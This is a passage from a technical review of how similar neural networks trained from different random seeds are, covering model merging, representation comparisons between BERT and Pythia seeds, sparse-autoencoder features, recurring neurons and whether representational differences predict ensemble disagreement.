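Here $a_\ell$ is a model's activations at layer $\ell$, and $W_{\ell+1}$ is the next layer's weight matrix. If ReLU also behaves roughly linearly between the two models' activations, layer $\ell$ of the averaged network produces $2^{-\ell}(a^A_\ell+a^B_\ell)$. The final layer then gives a scaled-down sum of the two models' outputs, so the averaged network predicts the same answers as an ensemble of the two. Its confidence is too low, but rescaling its outputs can correct this.

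Ito and colleagues reorder the hidden units to reduce interference between the models, not to match similar units. By adding weights, they could combine a network trained on handwritten digits with one trained on pictures of clothing. Their experiments use simple feed-forward and convolutional networks, and the effect needs plenty of spare width. Nobody has shown that it explains low loss barriers between transformers, but tuning a path only for low loss would favor units that merely avoid interfering with each other as much as units that truly match.

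Averaging the QK and OV products directly can also preserve the directions of two different heads, because the average can have a higher rank than either product. In GPT-2 Small, each product has rank 64, but the average of two can have rank 128. Maurya and colleagues use this extra rank deliberately. Their method merges each product as a unit by solving a least-squares problem, so it doesn't have to search for $M$ and $N$. It merges the network's parts in order, fitting each to the activations from those already merged. One can then reduce the merged product to its original rank or keep a higher one.

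With 20 image models, each fine-tuned for a different task, the merged model averaged 80.1 per cent accuracy at the original rank and 81.0 per cent at twice that rank. The best competing method reached 74.5 per cent, and the separate models averaged 89.8 per cent. All 20 models started from the same pretrained model, so they already shared a residual stream and a numbering of heads. The result supports merging products instead of separate weights, but it is not evidence that heads match across independently trained models.

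Testing whether the heads match requires comparing the heads themselves after alignment. Verma and Elbayad came close to this by measuring the correlation between paired units in attention and feed-forward layers. Alignment raised the average correlation considerably, but the average never exceeded 0.3. That figure may understate the similarity, because they paired single units, and two heads can carry the same information in rotated coordinates. Repeating the measurement with Li and Shen's rotations, and comparing the attention maps of the paired heads, would test the match much more directly than the barrier.

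## Comparing whole layers and the residual stream between seeds

If two models divide similar work differently among their heads, their residual streams should match more closely than their heads do. Bali and colleagues couldn't determine whether this is true because they scored heads and residual streams on different scales, but several other studies compare whole layers between seeds.

### A flexible map between BERT models

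Ren, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *All Roads Lead to Rome?*, compared the 25 MultiBERTs models. They averaged each layer's token vectors over a sentence, then trained a map from one model's sentence vectors to another's. The map is an invertible neural network, which can bend the space but can't merge two points. Each step leaves some of the coordinates, $e_a$, alone and changes the others, $e_b$, to

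$$e_b'=e_b\odot\exp(s(e_a))+t(e_a),$$

where $s$ and $t$ are learned functions and $\odot$ multiplies matching coordinates. Because $e_a$ hasn't changed, one can recompute $s$ and $t$ and undo the step.

The distance that remained after mapping was about 0.02 in layers 1 to 6 and rose from 0.03 to over 0.06 across layers 7 to 12. Fine-tuning the models on a task raised the maximum to 0.12 but hardly affected the early layers. Ren and colleagues suggest that early layers learn low-level features common to all text, while later layers capture meanings that allow several interpretations. They did not divide the distances by the size of the activations, so part of the rise could come from larger activations in later layers.

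They also stitched pairs of fine-tuned models together by passing the output of the first model's last layer through the map and into the second model's classifier. The tasks were judging whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), whether a film review is positive (SST-2) and whether two sentences mean the same thing (MRPC).

| Map | Distance on MNLI | MNLI accuracy | SST-2 accuracy | MRPC accuracy |
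|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.102 | 37% | 54% | 46% |
| PWCCA | 0.053 | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| Ordinary neural network | 0.037 | 30% | 64% | 54% |
| Invertible neural network | 0.046 | 76% | 74% | 86% |
| Random labels | – | 34% | 50% | 53% |

The invertible map preserved much of the information the second model uses, so the models' last layers contain similar information about these tasks. But a small distance between the mapped and target vectors does not reliably show that this information was preserved. The ordinary neural network produced the vectors closest to the targets, but it did no better than random labels on MNLI.

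The poor linear results are weaker evidence that the models differ by more than a linear map. Least squares gives the smallest training error of any linear map, but on the MNLI training sentences linear regression had a distance of 0.100, larger than the 0.055 for PWCCA, which is also linear. Either the regression had not reached its optimum or the two distances are not comparable.

Ren and colleagues also report that attention weights differed by only 0.0002 to 0.0004, about a hundredth of the distance between representations, and conclude that the models' attention is much more alike than their activations. This comparison doesn't show that heads are more stable than layers, because the two kinds of numbers have different scales. BERT's weight matrices usually start with a standard deviation of 0.02, so the average squared difference between two unrelated matrices would be just 0.0008.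 Attention maps also consist mostly of small numbers, because each row sums to 1.

### The same information, and two failed runs

A different approach is to test whether the same facts can be read from each model's activations. Van der Wal and colleagues trained probes on all ten seeds of five Pythia sizes, for seven tasks such as identifying parts of speech, names and the topic of a text. Each probe used a weighted average of all the layers, and its training penalised complexity. The probes' accuracy and complexity were similar across seeds, and both settled around training step 10,000 of 143,000.

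Each model gets its own probe, which can absorb any rotation or stretch of the activations. The result therefore shows that the seeds make the same linguistic information about equally easy to extract, but not that they arrange it in the same way. Despite this similarity, the seeds often gave different answers to multiple-choice questions. Cohen's kappa between seeds, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, settled at about 0.5. With four equally popular options, that means the same answer on about 62 per cent of questions.

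A failed training run can look like a seed effect, as it did for seeds 3 and 4, the two outliers among the 410-million-parameter models. Their loss spiked during training, and they scored more than two standard deviations below the other seeds on some tests. Van der Wal and colleagues computed statistics on the weights of every snapshot, such as their average size and variance, then fitted a statistical model that sorted the snapshots into five states. The normal runs passed through the states in order. The outliers entered one state too early, skipped the next and later returned to an earlier one, and their weights began to deviate long before their scores dropped.

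These states also predicted the final scores of the ten 410-million-parameter runs almost perfectly ($R^2=0.99$), but the two outliers account for most of the variation in those scores. With ten runs and four independent state counts, unrelated data would give an $R^2$ of about 0.44 on average. The values for the four smaller model sizes, from 0.03 to 0.75, are not clearly better than that. The states can identify a badly failed run, but there is little evidence that they explain ordinary differences between seeds.

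### One rotation between Pythia models

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, tested a much simpler map on nine seeds of the 70-million-parameter Pythia model. The test relies on sparse autoencoders, which split an activation $x$ into a few directions from a large learned set:

$$\hat x=b+\sum_k f_k(x)\,d_k.$$

The encoder computes the strengths $f_k(x)$, most of which should be zero, and the decoder stores the directions $d_k$ and the constant $b$. Each direction is called a feature, and researchers hope that it stands for one recognisable property of the text. Explained variance measures how well the sum reproduces the activations:

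$$\mathrm{EV}=1-\frac{\sum\|x-\hat x\|^2}{\sum\|x-\bar x\|^2}.$$

It is 1 for a perfect reconstruction, 0 for always predicting the mean $\bar x$, and negative for anything worse.

McCann applied an autoencoder trained on one seed's activations to those of the other seeds, at seven places in the residual stream. McCann then repeated the test after rotating each model's activations onto the first model's with an orthogonal Procrustes fit on the same tokens.

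| Measure | Before rotation | After rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | −2.11 to 0.75 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Average correlation of a feature's strengths in the two models | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.25 to 0.44 |
| Features with a correlation above 0.5 | 0 to 8% | 15 to 51% |

Rotating the whole residual stream can leave a model's output unchanged, so training is unlikely to give two seeds the same coordinates. The failure before rotation is therefore not evidence that the models learned different things.

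McCann goes further and argues that the rotations are statistically indistinguishable from ones drawn uniformly at random. One test uses the distance between the rotation $R$ and the identity matrix:

$$\|R-I\|_F^2=2d-2\,\mathrm{tr}(R).$$

A random rotation has a trace close to zero, so with $d=512$ the distance should be about 32.0, and the measured average was 31.99. The rotation between an early and a final snapshot of one run had a distance of only 16.81. By the same formula, a coordinate axis kept an average cosine of 0.72 with its old direction, so the coordinates drift during training but remain recognisable. This comparison covers only one layer of one model.

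The eigenvalues of the rotations between seeds also matched those of random rotations, and the rotations were not close to simple reorderings. In *Features of SAEs are universal*, a plain-language account of the work, McCann asks readers to examine this claim more closely than the others. Even if it is right, it shows only that the two coordinate systems are unrelated. A Procrustes fit between two models with nothing in common could also produce a random-looking rotation.

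### Why did the features match before the rotation?

Another of McCann's results seems to contradict the random rotation. Before any alignment, at least 99 per cent of features in the intermediate layers matched a feature in the other seed's autoencoder with a cosine similarity above 0.5. The best matches had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 to 0.93.

In 512 dimensions, a random rotation makes almost every direction nearly perpendicular to its original, with a typical cosine of about ±0.04. Each autoencoder has 4,096 features, and the best match among 4,096 unrelated directions would have an expected cosine of only about 0.16. If the residual streams differ by a random rotation, their features should match about that poorly.

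A decoder has to write in its own model's coordinates, so if those coordinates are rotated, features that describe the model's activations must rotate with them. This conflicts with McCann's explanation that the decoders match while the encoders read from a rotated space.

A more likely explanation is that all the autoencoders started from the same random weights and their decoders did not move far. McCann doesn't say, in the paper or the plain-language account, whether the starting weights were the same. If they were, two matching directions would have a cosine of 0.92 after each had moved independently by only about 16 degrees. The training set was small, with 65,536 tokens, or 16 per feature. A decoder close to its starting point could still work, because 4,096 random directions are more than enough to build any vector in 512 dimensions once the encoder has learned to combine them.

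Experiments with separately initialised autoencoders support the same conclusion. EleutherAI, the research group behind Pythia, trained two on the same layer of one Pythia-160M model and found that they shared only 53 per cent of their features. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that much larger autoencoders trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30 per cent.

The autoencoders in each of these pairs were trained on the same model, so no rotation separated them, yet they matched less closely than McCann's autoencoders for different models. The comparison is inexact because these counts use a stricter test for a match and because, as the 2025 Llama paper reports, the type of autoencoder McCann used is more stable than newer types.

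Retraining McCann's autoencoders from different random weights would show whether this explanation is right. If it is, the cosines before rotation should fall to around 0.16. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) describes a suitable measure, which trains several autoencoders from different random weights and counts how many contain a match for each feature. Applying it within one model first would show how much agreement to expect between two models.

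### What the restored variance shows

The high explained variance after rotation doesn't depend on this puzzle, but it is weaker evidence of shared features than it seems. McCann ran the same tests on a tiny transformer trained to match brackets, and also tested random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. The autoencoder reconstructed the noise with an explained variance of 0.94 to 0.98, compared with 0.98 to 0.99 for rotated activations from another seed. Data can therefore score almost as high by matching little more than the mean and covariance of the real activations.

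The correlations between feature strengths are more informative because they test whether a feature responds to the same tokens in both models. They rise clearly after rotation, so the seeds share some specific structure. But the share of features with a correlation above 0.5 ranges from only 15 per cent to about half across the seven places. A single rotation aligns the strongest directions of the residual stream but leaves many finer differences.

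The bracket models also show that components can differ between models even when the residual streams are similar. McCann aligned the weights of four models with those of a fifth, then measured how much replacing each of ten components with its average output raised the loss. The effects in one model correlated with those in another at only 0.52 to 0.69, although the models had almost the same outputs and shared their input and output weights. In one model, two of the eight heads did practically nothing, yet their value and output weights were about as large as those of working heads. Heads like these can vary freely between seeds, so comparing weights can overstate how much the models' computations differ.

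### Neurons that recur

Rotation can't explain differences between individual neurons, the hidden units of the feed-forward layers. The nonlinear function applies to each neuron separately, so rotating a layer of neurons would usually change the output, while reordering them would not. If two seeds had learned the same neurons, comparing every possible pair should reveal them.

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, ran this search on Stanford's GPT-2 models. They recorded activations on 100 million tokens and found each neuron's highest correlation with any neuron in each of four other seeds. As a baseline, they repeated the search after mixing the other model's neurons at random within each layer. They counted a neuron as universal if its average highest correlation was more than 0.5 above the baseline.

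| Model | Universal neurons |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 1.2% |
| Pythia-160M | 1.3% |
| GPT-2 Small | 4.2% |

In GPT-2 Medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons are universal. A neuron with a good match in one other seed usually had one in the rest too, typically at a similar depth. Most universal neurons are inactive on most text and respond strongly to something specific, such as a comma just before the current token or a medical text. A few control how much an attention head attends to the first token, which in effect switches the head on or off. So at least some of the neurons that control heads recur between seeds.

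Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, repeated the count on GPT-2 Small during training, using 5 million tokens. The share of neurons with a close counterpart rose from 4.7 per cent at step 100,000 to 5.7 per cent at step 300,000. At the later step, the share was 11.3 per cent with the threshold lowered to 0.4 and 2.4 per cent with it raised to 0.6. The exact figure therefore depends partly on the threshold, but most neurons have no close counterpart at any of these thresholds.

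Over 80 per cent of universal neurons stayed universal later in training. The rate was above 90 per cent in the last two layers and lowest in layers 2 to 5. Nandan and colleagues also report that switching off all universal neurons changed the model's predictions much more than switching off all the others. Taken literally, this would mean that GPT-2 Small hardly needs about 95 per cent of its feed-forward neurons, which is hard to believe without further checks.

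A low count of matching neurons doesn't rule out similar layers, because two models can represent the same property with different combinations of neurons.

### Do all capable models converge?

The hypothesis mentioned earlier, that more capable models of all kinds converge on one representation, is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Huh and colleagues proposed it in 2024 and take that representation to be a shared statistical picture of the world. Models that differ only in their seeds should be an easy case for the hypothesis.

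A weaker version of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis survived Gröger and colleagues' calibration, in which models converge only on which inputs are neighbours. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, models do not agree to the same extent on the distances between neighbours.

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) question whether similar representations imply similar reasoning. They studied 16 language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. Their main averages cover the 91 pairs among the 14 smaller models. These models differ in architecture, training data, tokeniser and size, so the results don't measure the effect of changing only the seed.

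For each model, Usama and Chang defined the decision point as the first layer where a simple classifier could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. Average CKA was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. They conclude that models encode problems similarly but produce answers differently.

The size of this drop is uncertain. The same paper reports a CKA of 0.944 for middle layers and 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274 after the decision point. The decision point is also just the place where a classifier first detects signs of success, and it may not be where the model's answer becomes fixed.

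Usama and Chang also found higher CKA on problems that most models failed (0.897) than on those most models solved (0.830). Within the four subjects, the gap was 0.110 for science, 0.084 for misconceptions, 0.007 for common sense and −0.122 for mathematics. These gaps average 0.02, compared with 0.067 for all problems pooled. Much of the pooled gap may therefore be due to the hard and easy problems having different mixes of subjects.

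Usama and Chang found, surprisingly, that untrained models were more similar to each other than trained ones. Pairs of randomly initialised networks, used as a control, had an average CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained pairs, and a nearest-neighbour measure ranked them the same way. Usama and Chang infer that similarity comes largely from the shared architecture, and that training makes models less similar.

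Another possible explanation is word overlap between the prompts. Usama and Chang compared activations at the last token of each prompt. An untrained head spreads its attention almost evenly, so its output there is roughly an average over the whole prompt. Random token vectors are nearly perpendicular, so two such averages are similar mainly when the prompts share many tokens. Untrained transformers therefore tend to produce much the same table of similarities between prompts, based on little more than word overlap. A trained model has to distinguish prompts that use similar words but need different answers, which lowers its agreement with that table. Two trained models could therefore score below two random ones even if they had learned many of the same things.

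## Ensembles: does representational difference go with disagreement?

A deep ensemble averages the probabilities that several networks, differing only in their random seeds, give to each answer. If every seed led to the same function, the average would be no better than a single member, so the success of deep ensembles is evidence that different seeds produce different functions. It is less clear whether differences in the members' representations can predict which networks will combine well.

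### Why members should make different mistakes

The benefit is easiest to calculate for models that predict a number. Let $k$ models predict $f_1,\dots,f_k$, with average $\bar f$, when the right answer is $y$. Each model's error is $(f_i-\bar f)+(\bar f-y)$. Squaring these errors and averaging them over the models removes the cross term, because deviations from an average add up to zero. Rearranging gives

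$$(\bar f-y)^2=\frac1k\sum_i(f_i-y)^2-\frac1k\sum_i(f_i-\bar f)^2.$$

The ensemble's squared error is the average squared error of its members minus the spread of their predictions, a result usually credited to Krogh and Vedelsby (1994). Suppose two models predict 3 and 5 and the answer is 4.5. Their squared errors are 2.25 and 0.25, which average 1.25. Both predictions lie 1 away from their mean of 4, so the spread is 1, and the ensemble's squared error is $1.25-1=0.25$.

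The ensemble's error can't exceed the average error of its members, but it isn't always lower than the best member's. In this example, the model that predicted 5 has the same error as the ensemble, 0.25. More disagreement doesn't by itself lower the ensemble's error. If the models had predicted 2 and 6, the spread would rise to 4 and the average error to 4.25, so the ensemble's error would still be 0.25.

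Accuracy on questions with fixed answers follows no such simple identity, and disagreement can even lower it. Suppose three models answer three yes-or-no questions by majority vote. The vote is always right if each model gets only one question wrong, and a different one each time, but it is always wrong if each model gets only one question right, again a different one each time. In both cases, any two models disagree on two of the three questions.

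### Measuring disagreement

The disagreement rate is the share of $N$ inputs on which two models give different answers:

$$\mathrm{Dis}=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf 1[f_1(x_n)\neq f_2(x_n)].$$

The more accurate two models are, the less they can disagree. Two models with 80 per cent accuracy can disagree on at most 40 per cent of inputs, but the maximum falls to 10 per cent if both are 95 per cent accurate. One correction, which Klabunde and colleagues credit to Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, divides the disagreement rate by the error rate. A disagreement rate of 8 per cent then becomes 0.4 for the less accurate pair and 1.6 for the more accurate pair, out of a possible 2.

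Cohen's kappa, which van der Wal and colleagues applied to the answers of different seeds, can also measure whether two models fail on the same inputs. *Exploring new ways* (2023) gives the formula

$$\kappa=\frac{e_{\text{obs}}-e_{\text{exp}}}{1-e_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Here $e_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of inputs on which the models are both right or both wrong, and $e_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected if their errors were independent. For two models with 80 per cent accuracy, $e_{\text{exp}}$ is $0.8^2+0.2^2=0.68$. If both fail on the same 10 per cent of inputs and each fails alone on another 10 per cent, $e_{\text{obs}}$ is 0.80 and $\kappa$ is 0.375.

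This version of kappa treats two different wrong answers as agreement. *Exploring new ways* therefore adds an error disagreement ratio, which is the number of inputs on which both models give different wrong answers divided by the number on which they give the same wrong answer.

The remaining option is to compare probabilities. For two models, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is the entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of their average prediction minus the average of their entropies:

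$$\mathrm{JSD}=H\!\left(\frac{p_1+p_2}{2}\right)-\frac{H(p_1)+H(p_2)}{2}.$$

*Measuring the Instability of Fine-Tuning* (2023) measures both how often models choose different answers and how far their probabilities diverge, because probabilities contain more information than the chosen answers. If two models give "yes" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, they choose the same answer, but their Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.063 nats. The divergence is only 0.0002 nats for probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, even though the models then choose opposite answers.

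*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) compares several of these measures by properties like those below.

| Measure | Separates different wrong answers | Adjusts for accuracy | Uses probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement rate | yes | no | no |
| Disagreement divided by error rate | yes | yes | no |
| Cohen's kappa on answers | yes | no | no |
| Cohen's kappa on errors | no | yes | no |
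| Jensen–Shannon divergence | yes | no | yes |

### Do different seeds reach different functions?

The usual explanation for the success of deep ensembles comes from *Deep Ensembles: A Loss Landscape Perspective* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019). As *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026) summarises it, networks trained from different seeds reach solutions that differ in their predictions as well as their weights. Methods that save compute by varying one trained network stay close to a single solution, so their members add less to the ensemble.

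The claim about predictions is the important part, because symmetries that preserve a network's function can make the weights of equivalent networks look unrelated. It also holds for language models, at least on the multiple-choice tests where Pythia models trained from different seeds often gave different answers.

Later work has weakened the link between this diversity and separate regions of low loss. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, cite Lion and colleagues (2024) as evidence that networks within one low-loss region can be as diverse as networks from several. Two networks with no loss barrier between them may still make different mistakes.

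### Correlating representations with predictions

One direct test is to take many networks that differ only in their seeds, measure how similar each pair's representations are, and check whether less similar pairs disagree more. The *ReSi* benchmark (2024) includes this test. According to *From Layers to Networks* (2026), *ReSi* computes rank correlations between similarity scores and differences in both accuracy and individual predictions. Its language models are BERT, the related ALBERT, and SmolLM2.

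ReSi mainly compares the last hidden layer because that layer is the classifier's input. This keeps the test close to behaviour but limits what a correlation could explain. If two models' last layers differ in ways their classifiers use, their predictions must differ too, wherever in the network the difference began. The earlier tests by Ding and colleagues also give little reason to expect a strong link between representational difference and disagreement in language models with different pretraining seeds.

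Kwok and colleagues built ensembles. They trained two copies of ResNet-20, a small image network, from the same starting weights, with the same data order and fully deterministic computation, so the copies stayed identical if left alone. They then changed one copy slightly and let both finish training.

Changing a single weight at the start of training was enough to produce a loss barrier between the finished networks. The change was smaller than the rounding noise of ordinary hardware, so fixing the seed may not reproduce a network unless the computation is also deterministic. Small changes made after 0.5 per cent of training produced much lower barriers, and after half of training only very large changes had any effect.

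Reordering the units to align the two copies did not lower the barriers. Kwok and colleagues take this as a sign of real functional differences, though they acknowledge that a better alignment might exist.

They then averaged the outputs of each pair and compared the ensemble's accuracy with the angular CKA between the two networks' last blocks. In ResNets trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, pairs with more dissimilar representations made more accurate ensembles. The trend also appeared with weight decay, and in a wider, shallower network with a slower start to training.

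The range of pairs explains much of this result. A copy changed slightly and late in training ends up almost identical to the original, so averaging the two gains almost nothing. A copy changed at the start is nearly an independent run. Almost any measure of how far two runs have drifted apart would rise with ensemble accuracy across that range. A test of whether CKA helps in choosing members would have to use only fully independent pairs and check whether the less similar ones still combine better.

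The trend did not appear in Kwok and colleagues' only ensemble test on a transformer, which used a pretrained vision transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. They point to a 1996 finding that averaging networks' weights can work about as well as averaging their predictions, but do not test whether this explains the result. Another possible explanation is that the fine-tuned copies differed mainly in directions that matter little for the task. For BERT, they found that CKA distance rose with the loss barrier, but they reported no ensembles.

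### Different weights, nearly the same predictions

Ying, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding*, compare seeds at several levels of one model in unusual detail. Their models predict brain activity in people watching films from the films' video, sound and transcript. All start from the same large pretrained transformer, Qwen3-Omni, whose weights stay fixed. Training fits a low-rank adapter (LoRA), which changes selected attention matrices by a product $\Delta W=BA$ of two much narrower matrices, and a readout that turns the transformer's activations into predictions.

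The team trained adapters from 15 seeds and compared all 105 pairs. The scores below compare the changes that the two adapters in each pair make to the original model. All are average cosine similarities except the last, which is a correlation.

| What the adapter changes | Agreement between seeds |
|---|---|
| Weights | 0.026 |
| Output of one module | 0.151 |
| Activations after one layer | 0.355 |
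| Activations after 16 layers | 0.595 |
| Activations at the layer used by the readout | 0.860 |
| Predictions | 0.934 |

We can infer almost nothing about what the adapters compute from the low agreement between their weights. Every row of $BA$ is a combination of the rows of $A$, which start out random and change little during training. Two seeds therefore produce nearly perpendicular updates even if the updates have the same effect on real inputs.

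In the rest of the table, single modules agree only weakly, yet the differences between them largely disappear by the time the model makes a prediction. When Ying and colleagues combined one seed's adapter with another seed's jointly trained readout, the score fell by only 0.0012 from about 0.33. This resembles model stitching without a trained map, and it works because the shared transformer gives all the adapters the same coordinates.

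Averaging over seeds accordingly gained little. The part of a prediction specific to one seed was about a tenth of the size of the whole prediction, and its correlation with the measured brain activity was −0.003. Averaging removes this noise, but ensembles of seeds stopped improving at about 12 members, while a member with a different readout or pretrained model still helped. This fits the standard formula for the error variance of an average of $n$ models,

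$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}\right),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the error variance of one model and $\rho$ the correlation between the errors of two. Adding members shrinks only the second term. If $\rho$ is 0.9, even an infinite ensemble removes just a tenth of the variance.

This result shows that predictions can be almost identical even when components agree only weakly. These adapters are not independently trained models, however, so seeds could still matter a lot when training starts from scratch.

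### Quality can hide the effect of diversity

Ying and colleagues also trained a varied pool of 261 models and scored 2,000 random ensembles of 20. The average correlation between members' errors explained only 5 per cent of the variation in ensemble scores, and the members' average quality explained 23 per cent, but the two together explained 97 per cent.

Models with more distinctive errors tended to be weaker, so the effects of diversity and quality masked each other. Diversity improved the ensemble, but the lower quality that came with it made the ensemble worse. Similarly, moving the predictions from 3 and 5 to 2 and 6 increased both their spread and their average error. A weak correlation between diversity and ensemble performance is therefore poor evidence that diversity doesn't matter, unless the study also accounts for the quality of the members.

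Turkoglu, Becker and colleagues (2022), in *FiLM-Ensemble*, report a case where more disagreement did not bring more accuracy. Their method trains one network with a separate set of scales and offsets for each ensemble member. On CIFAR-10, its members disagreed on about 7 to 9 per cent of images, compared with 6.8 per cent for a deep ensemble, which was still more accurate. Weaker individual members in FiLM-Ensemble could explain this. On the harder CIFAR-100, a four-member deep ensemble of ResNet-18 networks reached 81.6 per cent accuracy, FiLM-Ensemble 79.4 per cent and a single network 78.0 per cent.

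### Members that are nearly copies

BatchEnsemble is another attempt to get an ensemble for little more than the cost of one network. All members share a weight matrix $W$, and member $i$ rescales its rows and columns with two learned vectors:

$$W_i=W\circ(r_is_i^{\top}),$$

where $\circ$ multiplies matching entries. Zamyatin and colleagues trained four-member ensembles on handwritten digits. The BatchEnsemble members had a weight cosine of about 1 and almost never disagreed, even on unfamiliar images. The members of a deep ensemble had quite different weights and disagreed substantially.

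With ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, the pattern was the same:

| Method | Accuracy | JSD | Accuracy on corrupted images | JSD on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 94.1% | – | 55.8% | – |
| BatchEnsemble | 93.8% | 0.002 | 54.7% | 0.008 |
| Deep ensemble | 95.2% | 0.037 | 57.5% | 0.176 |

BatchEnsemble thus behaved like a single network. This may be partly because the next layer can undo the rescaling of a ReLU unit, so some differences between the members' parameters don't change the function they compute. Zamyatin and colleagues note that the original BatchEnsemble study reported better results with larger networks and longer training, so the method may not fail at every scale.

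Similar weights and similar predictions went together here, but one cannot be inferred from the other. The brain-encoding adapters had very different weights but similar predictions. Conversely, fine-tuning often changes a model's behaviour while changing its weights only slightly.

### Is low CKA the wrong way to choose members?

Usama and Chang argue that an ensemble improves when its members' errors are less correlated, and that low CKA is largely unrelated to this correlation. They recommend choosing models by how differently they behave, taking the difficulty of the problems into account.

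Their most direct evidence comes from splitting the problems by the answers two models gave. Average CKA was higher on problems where the models gave different answers than on those where they gave the same one:

| Problems on which the two models | CKA |
|---|---|
| gave the same answer | 0.906 |
| gave different answers | 0.951 |
| were both right | 0.897 |
| were both wrong | 0.959 |
| were right in one case and wrong in the other | 0.935 |

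This comparison divides the problems within each pair of models, so it doesn't test how to choose between pairs when building an ensemble. The groups also differ in difficulty. Two models that are both right have normally given the same answer, so the problems that both solved all fall into the first group, and those problems have the lowest CKA. The gap between 0.906 and 0.951 may therefore reflect how hard the problems are rather than whether the models agree. CKA also depends on the number of inputs, which varied between the groups.

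Usama and Chang add that models are most diverse on the problems they solve, because CKA is lower on those problems. But an ensemble gains nothing from two models that reach the same right answer in different ways. Usama and Chang treat low CKA as a sign of behavioural diversity here, although they advise measuring that diversity from the outputs.

The study did not build any ensembles. A proper test would select some ensembles by CKA, some by disagreement and some by accuracy alone, keep them all the same size, and compare them on new problems. It would also have to control for model quality, because the 14 smaller models range from 24.5 to 70.9 per cent accuracy, and picking the most unusual representations could mean picking the weakest models.

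Their recommendation is still sensible, for a simpler reason. An ensemble's answer depends only on its members' outputs, so once those are known for a set of problems, CKA isn't needed to calculate how well the ensemble does on them. CKA could be useful only for guessing how the ensemble will do on new problems, or when there are too few labelled examples to estimate how the members' errors correlate.

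### From layers to heads

None of these studies measured whether models with different attention heads disagree more. Ying and colleagues came closest, but the modules they compared combine the work of many heads.

A correlation between layer similarity and agreement in predictions can't fill this gap, because CKA can be close to 1 even if two models divide the same work differently among their heads. CKA can also stay high when the models disagree. For example, if one of the heads that decide the indirect-object task writes along a direction with little variance, a difference in that head could reverse the answer while hardly changing CKA.

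Usama and Chang make the related point that layers can look similar even when their heads differ. They switched off single heads in six models, using 30 problems that each model had solved. Switching off the most influential head changed 43 to 63 per cent of the answers in four models and 20 per cent in the other two. They attribute this gap to two designs of attention and note that CKA between whole layers does not reveal it. The attribution is doubtful, because the two Qwen2.5 models in the first group also use grouped-query attention, the design that Usama and Chang assign to the second group. Their broader point does not depend on the attribution.

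Bali and colleagues trained fifty seeds of one design, which would allow a more direct test on 1,225 pairs of models. For each pair, one could measure the similarity of the matched heads, the CKA of each layer and the divergence between predictions, then check whether head similarity helps predict that divergence after accounting for layer CKA and the models' losses. Each model appears in 49 pairs, so the pairs are not independent, and a significance test would have to shuffle whole models instead of pairs. Even a clear correlation could have a common cause, because the heads, layers and predictions of different runs probably diverge together. Showing that the heads cause the disagreement would require changing them deliberately.

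## Ensembles: what happens when representations or heads are made to differ

Internal differences and disagreement between models could be correlated because they share a cause, so deliberately changing the representations or heads is a stronger test. If this makes them very different but barely changes how much the predictions differ, that kind of internal difference is not what makes models disagree. But a change that damages a network also makes it disagree with others, so each member's accuracy matters as much as the disagreement.

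### Forcing one layer to differ

*Exploring new ways* describes a direct version of this test on image networks. A first ResNet34 (34 layers) trains on CIFAR-10 as usual. A second one then minimises

$$\mathrm{CE}(\hat y,y)+\lambda\,S(z_U,\hat z_U).$$

CE is the ordinary classification loss, and $z_U$ is the new network's activations at one chosen layer. A linear map predicts these activations from the first network's activations at the same layer, giving $\hat z_U$. $S$ measures how good the prediction is, here by explained variance. The map is trained to increase $S$ and the new network to decrease it, so the new network has to learn activations that no linear map can recover from the first network's.

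The penalty made the two representations almost completely dissimilar by CKA at middle layers. The networks' errors diverged much less, as these results for pairs of networks show. Kappa is the version of Cohen's kappa that compares errors, so a lower value means the networks share fewer errors.

| Penalised layer | Kappa | Accuracy of the new network | Accuracy of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.520 | 94.7% | 95.4% |
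| 1 | 0.456 | 94.4% | 95.6% |
| 3 | 0.455 | 94.3% | 95.5% |
| 8 | 0.454 | 94.4% | 95.6% |
| 13 | 0.444 | 94.6% | 95.7% |

Across ensembles of two to five networks, kappa fell by about 3 to 8 percentage points. If the first network is also 94.7 per cent accurate, the largest fall means that the share of images both networks get wrong drops from about 2.9 to 2.5 per cent.

One reason for the small effect is that the two networks became more similar again after the next layer that shrinks the image. Both still had to sort the same pictures into the same ten classes.

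### Pushing whole ensembles apart

Smerkous, Bai and Li (2024), in *Enhancing Diversity in Bayesian Deep Learning via Hyperspherical Energy Minimization of CKA*, train all the members together and push them apart at many layers. The obvious method is to add the members' average CKA to the loss. But CKA is the cosine of an angle, and a cosine is nearly flat around zero, so two networks that are almost alike would feel hardly any push. Smerkous and colleagues instead treat the networks' similarity tables as particles on a sphere that repel one another. Leaving out the weights they give to layers, the penalty is

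$$\frac{1}{LM(M-1)}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{m\neq m'}\big(\arccos\mathrm{CKA}(K_l^m,K_l^{m'})\big)^{-s},$$

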